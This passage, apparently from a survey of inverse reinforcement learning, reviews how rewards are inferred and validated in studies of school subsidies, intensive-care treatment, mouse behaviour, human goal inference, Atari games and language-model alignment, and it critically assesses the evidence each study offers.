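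Todd and Wolpin describe two earlier attempts to predict choices outside the data used to fit a model. Keane and Wolpin fitted a model of career choices to young men aged 16 to 26, then predicted their jobs at later ages. The model predicted white-collar employment better than a statistical model without inferred preferences, but predicted blue-collar employment less well. A version in which people didn't plan ahead gave absurd forecasts. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise studied a firm that offered workers over 55 a bonus to retire in 1982. Their model of forward-looking workers, fitted only to earlier data, predicted the effect of the bonus better than a simpler statistical model did. This test was harder than the first because the firm had changed the incentives.

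Todd and Wolpin's own test used a completely new policy, PROGRESA, which Mexico began in 1997. It paid poor families if their children attended at least 85% of school days. The payments were largest for grades 7 to 9, when many children leave school to work, and slightly larger for girls. Families received an average of $55 a month, about a quarter of their income, and over three-quarters of that money was for schooling.

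The government introduced part of the programme as a randomised experiment in 506 villages. It offered the payments to poor families in 320 villages and used the other 186 as a control group. The surveys covered 14,856 households in the programme villages and 9,221 in the control villages. Because the assignment was random, a model that correctly describes the control families should also describe families in the programme villages.

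In Todd and Wolpin's model, a couple decides when to have children and whether each child goes to school, works for wages or stays at home. The couple values having children, the children's schooling and time at home, and the household's consumption, which the children's wages increase. Todd and Wolpin estimated these preferences from the control families and from the other families before their school subsidies began, so no family in the data had ever received one.

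They could predict the effect of a subsidy anyway, because children's wages varied. Suppose a girl could earn 100 pesos a week. Sending her to school costs her family 100 pesos in lost wages, and a subsidy of 40 pesos reduces the loss to 60. A family whose daughter could earn only 60 pesos would face the same loss without any subsidy. Comparing families with different wages therefore reveals how parents respond to the cost of school. (The model also has to allow for the subsidised family being 40 pesos richer if the girl attends.)

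Todd and Wolpin then simulated the payments in their model and report that the predicted effects on schooling were close to those in the experiment. Their published paper, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), uses the same design. A model that only copied the control families' behaviour could not have predicted these effects, because none of those families had been offered the money.

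This is much stronger evidence than the percentage of taxi routes a model predicts correctly. It is like fitting a reward to the driver's ordinary trips, predicting what she will do after the roadworks begin, and then checking the prediction against what she does. Rawat and Rust say that Lee and colleagues' model of fiction readers had a similar success in a field experiment, but they give no figures.

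In the Mexico test, families in the control villages might have kept their children in school because they expected to join the programme later, which would have biased both the estimates and the experiment. The first survey took place before the programme started, so Todd and Wolpin checked whether their model fitted that year better than the next. It fitted both about equally well, and they concluded that there was no strong evidence of such an effect. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago built a different model of the same programme and found mixed evidence of the effect.

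The model also assumes that parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of a child's wages, which they may not do if they think of a child's earnings as partly the child's own. Attanasio and colleagues allowed the two to have different effects, but to estimate the difference they had to use data from families who were already receiving the payments. They therefore could not have used their model to make the prediction before the programme began.

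After checking the model, Todd and Wolpin used it to compare untried policies. They simulated doubling and halving the payments, paying a bonus only for finishing junior secondary school, and giving families money with no conditions. They also found a different schedule of payments that would increase schooling more at a similar cost. The experiment supports these predictions to different degrees. A different schedule also changes the weekly cost of school, which is what the experiment tested. The effect of a graduation bonus depends on how much parents value money that may be years away, and the model's predictions about family size would take even longer to check.

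## Clinical decisions and animal behaviour

Todd and Wolpin could check their predictions against a randomised experiment. Researchers who infer rewards from hospital records usually can't, because an untested treatment policy could kill patients, so they judge their results with the same kind of records they learned from. Experiments on animals are easier to arrange, and they usually aim to explain behaviour rather than improve it.

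Most of the medical work uses MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The field is still small. *State of the Art of Machine Learning–Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a 2022 review of intensive care, covers six papers on treatment decisions. Two of them used IRL, and all six used data from US hospitals.

### Seven rewards for treating sepsis

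Sepsis is a severe infection that makes organs fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they have no agreed rule for how much of each to give. *Deep inverse reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment* (Yu, Ren and Liu, 2019) tries to infer the reward behind doctors' choices. The method uses a small decision tree to find the measurements that most influence whether patients die. These were the pressure of oxygen in the blood and the prothrombin time, which measures how slowly blood clots. IRL then weighs these factors against each other. The inferred reward therefore depends on patients' deaths as well as doctors' behaviour.

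Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, applied the model to 14,012 patients, of whom 14.5% died. They described a patient's state by 30 features, such as age, laboratory results and vital signs, and updated it every hour. An action was one of five doses of fluid combined with one of five doses of vasopressor. The reward depended on how certain indicators changed from one hour to the next:

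reward = w₁ tanh(change in indicator 1) + w₂ tanh(change in indicator 2) + …

The tanh function flattens for large values, so one sudden jump cannot dominate the sum. Yu and Huang chose three pairs of indicators and combined them in seven ways, and the algorithm adjusted the weights. They then estimated how many patients would die under the best policy for each reward.

| Indicators in the reward | Estimated mortality |
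|---|---|
| Two scores of organ failure | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | 17.2% |
| Oxygen and clotting | 14.7% |
| Organ failure, blood pressure and lactate | 14.1% |
| Organ failure, oxygen and clotting | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, oxygen and clotting | 11.3% |
| All six | 12.2% |
| Doctors' actual treatment | 14.5% |

The best result is a mortality rate more than three percentage points below the doctors'. But it comes from combining two pairs of indicators, one that did no better than the doctors and one that did worse. Yu and Huang explain this as a balance between short-term signs and long-term survival, which is possible, but they had no new patients to check it on. The article also doesn't list the inferred weights, so doctors can't see which trade-offs the method attributes to them.

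### How to estimate deaths that didn't happen

Yu and Huang calculated the 11.3% in two steps. They first estimated the total reward the new policy would collect, giving more weight to recorded patients whose treatment resembled what the policy would choose. They then looked up the mortality of past patients with that level of expected reward.

The first step relies on very little data. Suppose a learned policy has a 90% chance of agreeing with the doctors in each hour, independently of the other hours. Over three days, only about one patient in 2,000, or about seven of the 14,012, would have received exactly the treatment it recommends. Yu and Huang acknowledge that such estimates are noisy and propose a less noisy one, but its possible bias grows with the length of the stay.

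The second step assumes that a policy with a higher expected reward would lower mortality accordingly. But in the records, patients in better condition have both a higher expected reward and a lower risk of dying, so the two would be related even if treatment made no difference.

The policies can also be unstable. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* tested the same type of learning algorithm on sepsis and found that the recommended treatments could change significantly with the choice of features, the length of the time step, the reward function, and the random numbers used in training.

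Another difficulty is that doctors see things that nobody records. Suppose a group of patients look identical in the records, but a doctor can tell at the bedside that half of them are sicker. She gives the sicker half a high dose of a drug, and 30% of them die, whereas 40% would have died on a low dose. She gives the others a low dose, and 10% die. Because the records don't distinguish the two halves, an algorithm would predict that giving everyone the low dose would cut overall mortality from 20% to 10%, when it would actually raise it to 25%.

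Yu and Huang's policies recommended about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than the doctors gave. Lower doses may be better for patients, but hidden differences in how ill the patients were could lead to the same recommendation.

The inferred reward can also be distorted when the data leave out how ill a patient was, as they left out the driver's school run. Doctors' mistaken beliefs about a drug can distort it too, as the tennis players' mistaken beliefs about their serves did.

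### When to take a patient off a ventilator

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, did publish their weights. They studied when doctors take patients off a breathing machine and how much propofol, a sedative, the doctors give. Patients taken off too early may need to go back on, and keeping them on too long raises costs and the risk of complications.

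The researchers used 707 admissions and 13 features, such as heart rate, age and oxygen levels, and divided each stay into ten-minute steps. Staff measure some of these features only once every several hours, so the researchers had to use a statistical model to fill in most of the values. They left out patients who weren't successfully discharged, which removes many of the cases where the decisions may have gone wrong.

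The researchers wrote seven reward terms with guidance from clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital and tried to infer the weights with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, but it did not converge. The algorithm compares feature totals, which depended heavily on how long patients stayed, and that was affected by factors such as bed shortages. They switched to Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, which evaluates each choice separately, and got the following weights.

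| Reward term | Inferred weight |
|---|---|
| Vital signs stay within a safe range | 0.26 |
| Penalty for sharp changes in vital signs | 0.06 |
| Patient comes off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Patient stays off it | 0.12 |
| Penalty for being off it with poor oxygen readings | 0.08 |
| Each further period on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| Penalty for going back on it | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors prioritise keeping vital signs in range and limiting extra time on the ventilator. The second conclusion is doubtful because the published formula gives the term for further ventilator time a plus sign, and the weights can't be negative, so a high weight would reward keeping the patient on the machine. The plus sign may be a misprint, but it reverses the meaning of the largest weight in the table.

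The test provides evidence against some sets of weights, but it hardly distinguishes the inferred weights from equal ones. The policy computed from the inferred reward chose the same action as the doctors 53.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for a policy that gave all seven terms equal weight. Policies based on three random sets of weights matched the doctors only 14% to 24% of the time.

The inferred policy agreed with the doctors on 99.7% of ventilator decisions. However, the test set has over 1,000 ten-minute decisions per admission, and doctors connect or disconnect the machine in only a handful of them. A useless rule that always left the ventilator as it was would probably score about as well. The sedative decisions were more difficult, and agreement on them was 54.2%.

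Agreement with doctors is also an odd measure of quality if the doctors might be wrong. The sedation policy matched them 44.5% of the time in cases where the patient came off the ventilator successfully and only once. It matched them more often, 63.4% of the time, in cases where the patient went on the ventilator more than once, which the researchers trusted less and called "non-expert" data.

### Showing the reward to a doctor

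An inferred reward can also be useful for doctors to inspect. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez designed one for this purpose in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*. They studied how doctors use fluids and vasopressors to treat low blood pressure, using records of 16,502 patients divided into half-hour steps.

The researchers used a form of adversarial IRL, which normally requires trying out policies. Since they could not do this on real patients, they used simulated ones. They predicted what would follow a treatment from what had happened to past patients in a similar state who received it. These predictions are least reliable for treatments that doctors rarely give, so the researchers started from a policy that already imitated the doctors.

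Intensive-care doctors told the researchers that they think in ranges, such as an acceptable or a worrying blood pressure. The researchers therefore limited the reward to five measurements and divided each into low, medium and high, with boundaries that the program learned. This gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, each with its own reward. A penalty on large weights left only about 73 combinations with a reward that mattered.

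The initial imitation policy matched the doctors' actions 73.7% of the time. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) matched them less often, at 71.1% with an unrestricted neural network and 64.4% with a readable reward. However, an intensive-care specialist could check the readable reward.

He agreed with the broad pattern, which rewarded higher blood pressure and urine output. The boundary for low blood pressure, around 47, was lower than he expected, but it made sense to him because a doctor might act at 55 to avoid 47. He was less convinced by some of the middling rewards, which put more weight on creatinine (a sign of kidney function) than on blood pressure, although these treatments do little to change creatinine. The middling rewards also varied when the researchers repeated the training, while the extreme ones stayed much the same.

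This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, and it resembles Rust showing his predictions to Zurcher. But the specialist saw only one reward function, so it isn't clear that he would have rejected a wrong one. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez also point out that their "clinician" is a mixture of many people. If half the doctors are cautious with vasopressors and half are aggressive, the inferred reward may describe a moderate approach that none of them takes.

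*Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a 2026 simulation study, notes that clinical IRL assumes that doctors act nearly optimally, that their actions reflect a coherent reward, and that the records cover enough of their decisions. All three assumptions seem doubtful in the studies above.

### Thirsty, tired and exploring

A mouse's reward is easier to study, because researchers can control what it needs. But its needs also change. A thirsty mouse runs towards water, drinks, and then wants something else, so a single fixed reward would describe it badly. One solution is to let the weights depend on time:

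R(s, a, t) = w₁(t)φ₁(s, a) + w₂(t)φ₂(s, a) + …

*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) applies inverse reinforcement learning to mice in a labyrinth, modelling their rewards as changing gradually. It also fits the method to simulated movements in a five-by-five grid, where the true reward is known.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) analysed mice moving through a labyrinth with 127 nodes, an entrance and a water port. Two groups of ten mice explored it freely in the dark for seven hours, and the experimenters had restricted one group's water beforehand. The analysis used about 200 recorded trajectories from each group. It assumes that a mouse switches between a few separate intentions, each with its own reward, rather than letting the reward drift.

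For the water-restricted mice, the method found two intentions, which the researchers called "thirsty" and "tired". Under the "thirsty" intention, a mouse takes the best path to the water port, and under the "tired" one, it heads back to the entrance and stays there. The mice usually started a trajectory in the "thirsty" state and moved towards "tired" as they drank. For the mice with free access to water, the method found "tired" again, along with "exploring", in which a mouse lingers in the labyrinth.

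The researchers report that sudden switches described the animals' behaviour better than smooth changes did. This comparison is useful but depends on what each model allows. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a reward that can change at any moment is harder to identify than a fixed one, because several rewards may fit at every time step. Its method selects the reward with the fewest switches, while other methods assume gradual random drift. In both cases, part of what the analyst learns about how goals change comes from the assumption.

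The names are interpretations too. A mouse that returns to the entrance and stays there may be tired, but it may also feel safer there. The name "thirsty" has much better support, because the experimenters made one group of mice thirsty by restricting their water, and the method found water-seeking in that group.

Animals also respond to what happened earlier. A mouse that has just left the water port may choose differently from one that hasn't found it yet, even at the same junction. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke et al., 2025) lets both the reward and the policy depend on recent history. On real animal data, its model outperformed versions without this dependence.

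However, some effects of history have little to do with goals. In *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, a 2026 study, mice turned a wheel left or right for a drink. One direction was rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the better direction changed about every 125 to 175 trials. The mice's choices depended largely on perseveration, the tendency to repeat earlier choices. A researcher using IRL without a term for habit could mistake this repetition for a preference for turning left.

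The newest work covers less artificial behaviour. In the October 2026 preprint *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues studied mice hunting crickets and found that they switched between a small set of objectives during a hunt. In a second experiment, they tracked how rewards changed as mice learned a labyrinth with cues. The models predicted held-out actions and generated long stretches of behaviour that shared key features with the mice's own. Generating behaviour is the harder test because small errors can accumulate.

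### How people read goals

People constantly infer goals from behaviour, and they may do it in roughly the same way as IRL. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested this in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. They showed people short animations of a dot moving around a simple maze, told them the dot was an intelligent alien, and asked which of three marked places it was heading for.

They model the alien as preferring short paths and choosing its steps by softmax. They then use Bayes' rule to infer its goal from its path, as Ziebart and colleagues did to guess taxi drivers' destinations.

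The researchers compared three versions of this model. In the first, the alien has one fixed goal. In the second, its goal can change along the way. In the third, it may have to stop somewhere before going on to its final goal. They also tested a simple rule that looks only at the latest movement and guesses that the goal is the place it points towards.

In the first experiment, 16 people judged the alien's goal while it was still moving. In the second, another 16 saw the path and then judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien complete up to four journeys and then predicted its path from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's answers and the average human judgement, where 1 is perfect agreement.

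| Model | Goal while moving | Goal at an earlier point | Path from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The correlations of 0.95 to 0.97 are high, but the simple rule also reached 0.96 in the first experiment. Most of the animations couldn't separate the two explanations, because an alien going straight to its goal is also pointing at it. The exceptions were a few mazes where the quickest way to B was through a gap in the wall, so an alien that went round the wall probably wasn't heading there. People remembered this and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the latest movement fitted both equally well, whereas the simple rule gave both about the same rating.

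The third experiment separates the explanations much more clearly. If an alien repeatedly went out of its way to pass the same spot, people expected it to do so again from a new starting point. Neither the simple rule nor the model with one fixed goal could predict this.

No single version of the model was best in every experiment. The version with a possible stop was the best in the third experiment and nearly the worst in the second. Baker and colleagues suggest that people use different ideas of a goal in different situations, but the theory would be more convincing if it included a rule for predicting which idea they will use. The researchers also fitted settings such as the alien's consistency separately for each experiment.

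*Help or Hinder*, by Ullman, Baker and colleagues, extended the approach to social goals, such as whether one figure is helping another up a hill or getting in its way. All of these experiments measure whether the model agrees with human observers, not whether the observers are right about anyone's goals. People who share an assumption about rational behaviour will also share the mistakes it leads to.

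### Is the reward in the head?

A model that predicts a mouse's behaviour perfectly may still be wrong about what happens in its brain, because we can write down a reward that reproduces any behaviour. We can set the reward for turning left at a junction to the logarithm of the probability that the mouse turns left there, and do the same for every other action and state. At each junction, the exponentials of these rewards add up to one, and the logarithm of one is zero, so in the softmax model the future adds nothing to the value of any action. A softmax model with this reward therefore chooses each action with the same probability as the mouse. But the reward only restates what the mouse did, and the same method would work for something without goals, such as a leaf blown by the wind.

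An inferred reward is more informative when it is much simpler than the behaviour. Two intentions can account for the mice's paths through the labyrinth's 127 nodes, which is a real discovery about their behaviour, but the intentions could still be a convenient summary of several habits. To test this, experimenters could let the water-restricted mice drink before they enter the labyrinth, which should make the "thirsty" intention disappear. They could also move the water port. After finding the new port, a mouse pursuing water should soon take efficient paths to it from other parts of the labyrinth, while one following a habit would keep returning to the old place.

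Researchers can also compare inferred rewards with brain signals. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the behaviour of mice exploring an arena with no explicit reward, and compared them with recordings of dopamine, a chemical that carries reward-related signals. The average inferred reward and the average dopamine signal correlated at around 0.3. The researchers say this suggests that detailed features of such signals "can be decoded from behavior alone".

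That is a strong claim for a correlation of 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Dopamine may also vary with movement itself. The inferred reward is calculated from movement, so it could correlate with dopamine even if neither measured what the mouse wanted. A fairer test would first predict dopamine from movement alone, then check whether adding the inferred reward improves the prediction.

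Comparing rival models also helps. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, a 2025 study, fitted several models to the behaviour of mice choosing between two options whose payoffs switched. The experimenters set the rewards, so this wasn't IRL. Models in which mice update their beliefs by Bayes' rule fit both the choices and the dopamine release better than standard reinforcement learning did. The recordings could have favoured the other models, so their agreement with the choices is evidence for the Bayesian models.

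Even this shows only that a brain signal correlates with a quantity in the model. To show that the quantity guides behaviour, experimenters would have to raise or suppress the signal and test whether the mouse's choices shift as the inferred reward predicts.

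## Video games and written language

A video game's true reward is written into its code, whereas a mouse's is unknown. Games for the Atari 2600, an old console that researchers often use to test reinforcement learning, keep a score. Researchers can hide the score, infer a reward from recorded play, train a new player on the inferred reward, and count the points it gets.

### No better than random play

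Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) ran this test with adversarial IRL in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*. At the time, programs trained on the score outperformed people on about 70% of Atari games, but no IRL algorithm had reached human level. The demonstrator was also a program trained on the real score, and the researchers gave their algorithm eight recordings of the demonstrator's play.

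Raw images make the problem much larger. The state of an Atari game consists of 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for a simulated humanoid robot. The reward can also change abruptly, since a shot that misses by one pixel scores nothing. Good players may dodge an obstacle by going left or right, and a learner that rewards both about equally may drift between them and crash.

The researchers first changed the standard algorithm only enough for it to accept images. In Enduro, a racing game, this version scored zero, the same as random play. One reason was that the discriminator, the network that distinguishes the expert's moves from the learner's, had memorised the recordings. When the researchers showed it new moves by the same expert, it rejected far too many. They then made three changes to fix the algorithm.

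1. They compared the expert with several rounds of the new player's games, not just the latest 1,024 steps.
2. They rescaled the reward after each update, so that its average and spread stayed the same while the player was learning from it.
3. They compressed each image into a short list of numbers before computing the reward. Standard compression tended to lose small objects such as the ball in Pong, so they designed a version that assigns every pixel to a type of object.

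In Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, the repaired algorithm played nearly as well as the expert. Most of the improvement came from the first repair, and compression made no difference. In Enduro, the new player learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but not to avoid other cars. It scored some points, while the expert scored over 400.

Even a high score in this test wouldn't prove that the algorithm had found the game's reward. If adversarial IRL works perfectly and the reward can depend on the action, it learns the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking that action. This is the empty kind of reward described at the end of the last section, which only restates the behaviour. A reward that depends on the state alone can't restate the behaviour so directly, and in Catcher it worked about as well as one that could depend on the action.

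### Reaching and passing the demonstrator

In *IQ-Learn*, Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) introduced a method that learns only Q, the long-run value of each action, and derives both the policy and the reward from it. This avoids training two networks against each other. They report expert performance on Atari games from images, with scores three to seven times those of earlier methods after a third as much practice.

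Later results still vary by game and by how much practice the player gets. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) gave each method 400,000 steps and ten recordings of a trained program. In Space Invaders, the trained program averaged 446 points, the new method 323 and Tucker and colleagues' baseline 148. In BattleZone, the averages were 22,300, 14,400 and 1,200, in the same order. More recently, Bajgar and colleagues tested their method on two Atari games and described it as the first to estimate a probability distribution over rewards from raw pixels.

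All of these methods try to match the demonstrator, so a mediocre demonstrator leads to a mediocre player. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) also uses a ranking of the demonstrations. Its method, T-REX, cuts the recordings into clips and trains a network to give a higher total reward to clips from higher-ranked recordings. If the worst runner covers 100 metres and the best covers 300, a reward that explains the ranking may also favour a run of 600. The ranking also rules out the reward of zero everywhere, which would make every clip equally good.

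The trained players often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. In the tests with simulated robots, however, the researchers ranked the demonstrations by their true reward, so the ranking contained some information about the reward the method had to infer. They also report good results with noisy rankings, and with recordings of a gradually improving learner, which can be ranked by when they were made.

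*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reports an even larger gain. Its method, ILDE, averaged 5.33 times the demonstrator's score across six Atari games, compared with 0.37 times for an adversarial method called VAIL. But ILDE still averaged 4.71 times the demonstrator's score when the researchers removed its adversarial reward, so most of its advantage seems to come from its incentives to explore. In many Atari games, a player that survives and reaches new screens gets points regardless of what the demonstrator wanted, so a high score may be weak evidence that the inferred reward is accurate.

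Using programs as demonstrators also makes the test easier, because the programs were trained to maximise the score. People may play for other reasons, and *Beyond Winning and Losing* (2018) proposes an IRL method for studying their motives. In *Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), two human experts played a game in which every target was worth one point. The researchers inferred a reward from each expert's play and used it to change the targets' point values, so that other people would learn the expert's strategy. They prefer to treat such a reward as information about behaviour, because it may not represent anything the expert found rewarding.

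### Writing as a series of choices

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. This makes writing a Markov decision process:

- The state is the prompt and the text so far.
- The action is the next token.
- The transition dynamics add that token to the text, with certainty.
- The policy is the language model, which gives every possible token a probability.

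A written answer is then a demonstration. Suppose the prompt is "What colour is the sky?" and someone writes "The sky is blue". The first state is the question alone, and the action is "The". The second state is the question followed by "The", and the action is "sky". The demonstration ends when the writer stops, which also counts as an action.

Developers usually train on such answers by supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model to increase

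log P(first token) + log P(second token) + …

where each probability depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens of the written answer. This is behaviour cloning: the text so far is the situation, the next token is the action to copy, and nothing in the formula is a reward. As with a cloned driver, errors can compound, because in use the model continues its own text.

Text has one advantage over helicopters and robot arms because its dynamics are known exactly. But a model that only adds tokens can't undo a mistake. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with a small simulated maze where the agent's moves go wrong 10% of the time. When the agent could return to the path, an IRL method that practised succeeded over 11% more often than one that learned only from recordings, but the difference was much smaller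 when it couldn't return.

### A reward inside the language model

Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted IQ-Learn to text. A language model computes a number for each candidate token and turns these numbers into probabilities with a softmax. The researchers treat the numbers as Q-values and, much as Bajgar and colleagues do, subtract the value of what follows to get an implied reward for each token.

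For each token of a written answer, training then minimises

−log P(token) + λ × (implied reward)²

With λ = 0, this is ordinary fine-tuning. The second term keeps the implied rewards small, much like one of Ng and Russell's tie-breakers. It also links each choice to the value of what follows, which cloning does not do.

The experiments used T5 and PaLM 2 models on summaries, school mathematics and translation. IRL generally did as well as fine-tuning or slightly better. For English-to-German translation, the researchers used 285 million examples and measured BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human one. Fine-tuning scored 32.3. When IRL learned from the written translations alone, it scored 34.6 with the value of λ that did best on separate validation data. IRL also gave more varied answers in the T5 experiments. This could be useful if people later compare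 the answers, but the researchers haven't tested it.

The extra computation was modest. With the largest T5 model, a training step took 1.36 seconds instead of 1.03. A version that also trained on its own output needed another 1.8 seconds to generate it.

Adversarial training was much harder to stabilise, partly because a language model controls when its text ends. The model can avoid negative rewards from the discriminator by ending the text at once, or collect more positive rewards by writing as much as possible. The researchers reduced the problem for T5 by starting from a fine-tuned model and sometimes continuing to clone the written answers during training, but they still found training very difficult to stabilise with PaLM 2.

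They also checked whether the reward implied by the version that practised was higher for better answers. The rank correlation, where 1 means the reward orders the answers perfectly, was 0.64 for one measure of summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for mathematics. Fine-tuning alone gave values close to zero.

The first two measures count how much an answer's wording overlaps with a human one, so a reward could correlate well with them by giving higher scores to text that resembles the demonstrations. The mathematics score depends only on the final number, and the low correlation there suggests that the reward is a much better measure of whether a solution looks right than of whether it is correct.

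### Telling quality from style

In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) trained a separate classifier to act as the reward. The obvious approach, training it to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own answers and rewarding answers it classifies as demonstrations, may fail because the demonstrator and the model write differently. The classifier may learn to detect favourite verbs or a type of formatting, and the model would then earn reward by copying them without becoming more helpful.

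Sun and van der Schaar therefore fine-tuned the model on the demonstrations first, then trained the classifier to tell the model's answers after fine-tuning from its answers before. Both sets of answers come from versions of the same model, so more of the difference between them should reflect what it learned from the demonstrations. The classifier can then push the model further in the same direction.

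GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, about 25,600 to test harmlessness with GPT-2 and 42,700 to test helpfulness with the two-billion-parameter Gemma. The fine-tuned model then wrote several answers to each prompt, and the reward function was used to pick one. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred this answer to two alternatives.

| Test | Alternative | Inferred reward wins | Tie | Inferred reward loses |
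|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Fine-tuned model's ordinary answer | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmlessness | Answer picked by a reward from preference comparisons | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Helpfulness | Fine-tuned model's ordinary answer | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Helpfulness | Answer picked by a reward from preference comparisons | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

The inferred reward clearly gives some improvement over fine-tuning alone. Sun and van der Schaar say that it also matches the reward learned from comparisons, but it did better than that reward on harmlessness and worse on helpfulness. GPT-4, the judge, may also have favoured the inferred reward because it was learned from demonstrations that GPT-4 had written.

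### Newer methods, and rewards that people can read

In late 2025, two groups tried to infer rewards for reasoning. Language models usually learn to reason from problems whose answers a program can check, but many questions have no such check. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a model and a critic together, using only questions with expert answers. The critic learns to tell the expert's answers from the model's, while the model learns to write answers that are harder to distinguish from the expert's. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a reward from experts' written reasoning. This reward can score individual steps as well as whole solutions, which could help locate the step where an argument goes wrong. Inferring rewards for reasoning is hard because a solution can read like an expert's and still end in the wrong number,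 as the low correlation for mathematics in the DeepMind study shows.

Other researchers want a reward that people can inspect. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the reward as a computer program. They report good results in simulated tasks, including some on Android phones.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) reduces each answer to eight numbers, including helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the answer's length, and how much it deals with certain topics. A simple classifier learns to tell demonstrations from the model's answers using 44 terms: these numbers, their squares and their products. The squares let the reward peak at a middle value, such as a moderate length.

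GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and each audience had its own reward. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and another language model compared its answers with those of the original Qwen. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won, excluding ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
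| Fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Inferred reward | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then inferred reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation | 82.0% | not reported |
| Fine-tuning, then helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward | 73.8% | not reported |

Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Here, the demonstration was the preferred answer in each pair and the model's own answer was the rejected one. The inferred reward's advantage over this method is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap slightly.

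In the last row, maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly made the fine-tuned model worse, but a reward that used those scores to describe the demonstrations made it better.

The reward was worse at choosing among finished answers. In a separate test with a different model, it picked one of 16 answers, and its choice beat a random one 58% of the time. For adults the figure was 54%, which is within the range of chance.

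Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, and other language models scored and judged the answers. Using models is convenient for testing a method, but a reward that captures how GPT-5.1 answers children may not match what a parent or teacher would want.

### Why comparisons became the usual source

Developers usually use demonstrations only to fine-tune the language model, and train the reward model on preference comparisons. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

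Reward models usually treat a comparison as a softmax choice between two answers, like the driver's choice between two routes, so the normalising sum Z has only two terms. For a demonstration, Z would include every answer the writer could have given, which is about 10⁴⁷⁰ terms for 100-token answers with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Learning from comparisons is therefore ordinary classification and doesn't require listing or sampling the alternatives.

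Comparisons also worked in games where adversarial IRL had failed. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of clips from Atari games, and trained agents on a reward fitted to their choices. Tucker and colleagues report that these agents matched agents trained on the real score in most games. But the method needed thousands of judgements, which people had to keep supplying during training.

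For language models, comparisons have the further advantage of covering the answers a model really writes, including the bad ones. Suppose a model sometimes invents a source. Careful human answers contain no invented sources, so we can't learn from them whether an invented source is worse than a dull or slightly incomplete answer. A person who compares an answer of each kind tells us directly. Both answers usually come from the same model, so we can't predict the person's choice just from who wrote each answer, the shortcut that Sun and van der Schaar had to work around. As with the simulated runner, people can often judge an answer that they couldn't have written.

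But a comparison can only rank the answers being compared. If a model gives two wrong answers to a medical question, choosing the less dangerous one doesn't reveal the right treatment, whereas a single answer from a doctor would. Sun and van der Schaar add that judgements between similar answers are noisy, that a model needs new comparisons as it changes, and that annotators may be unable to see private data. Demonstrations often exist already, such as in the records of an experienced customer-support team.

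In their experiments, fine-tuning on the preferred answers from a comparison dataset hardly improved the model, while fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers improved it a lot. The better of two weak answers can still be a poor demonstration. This result depends on having a strong writer to learn from, and there may not be one for tasks at the limit of human ability.

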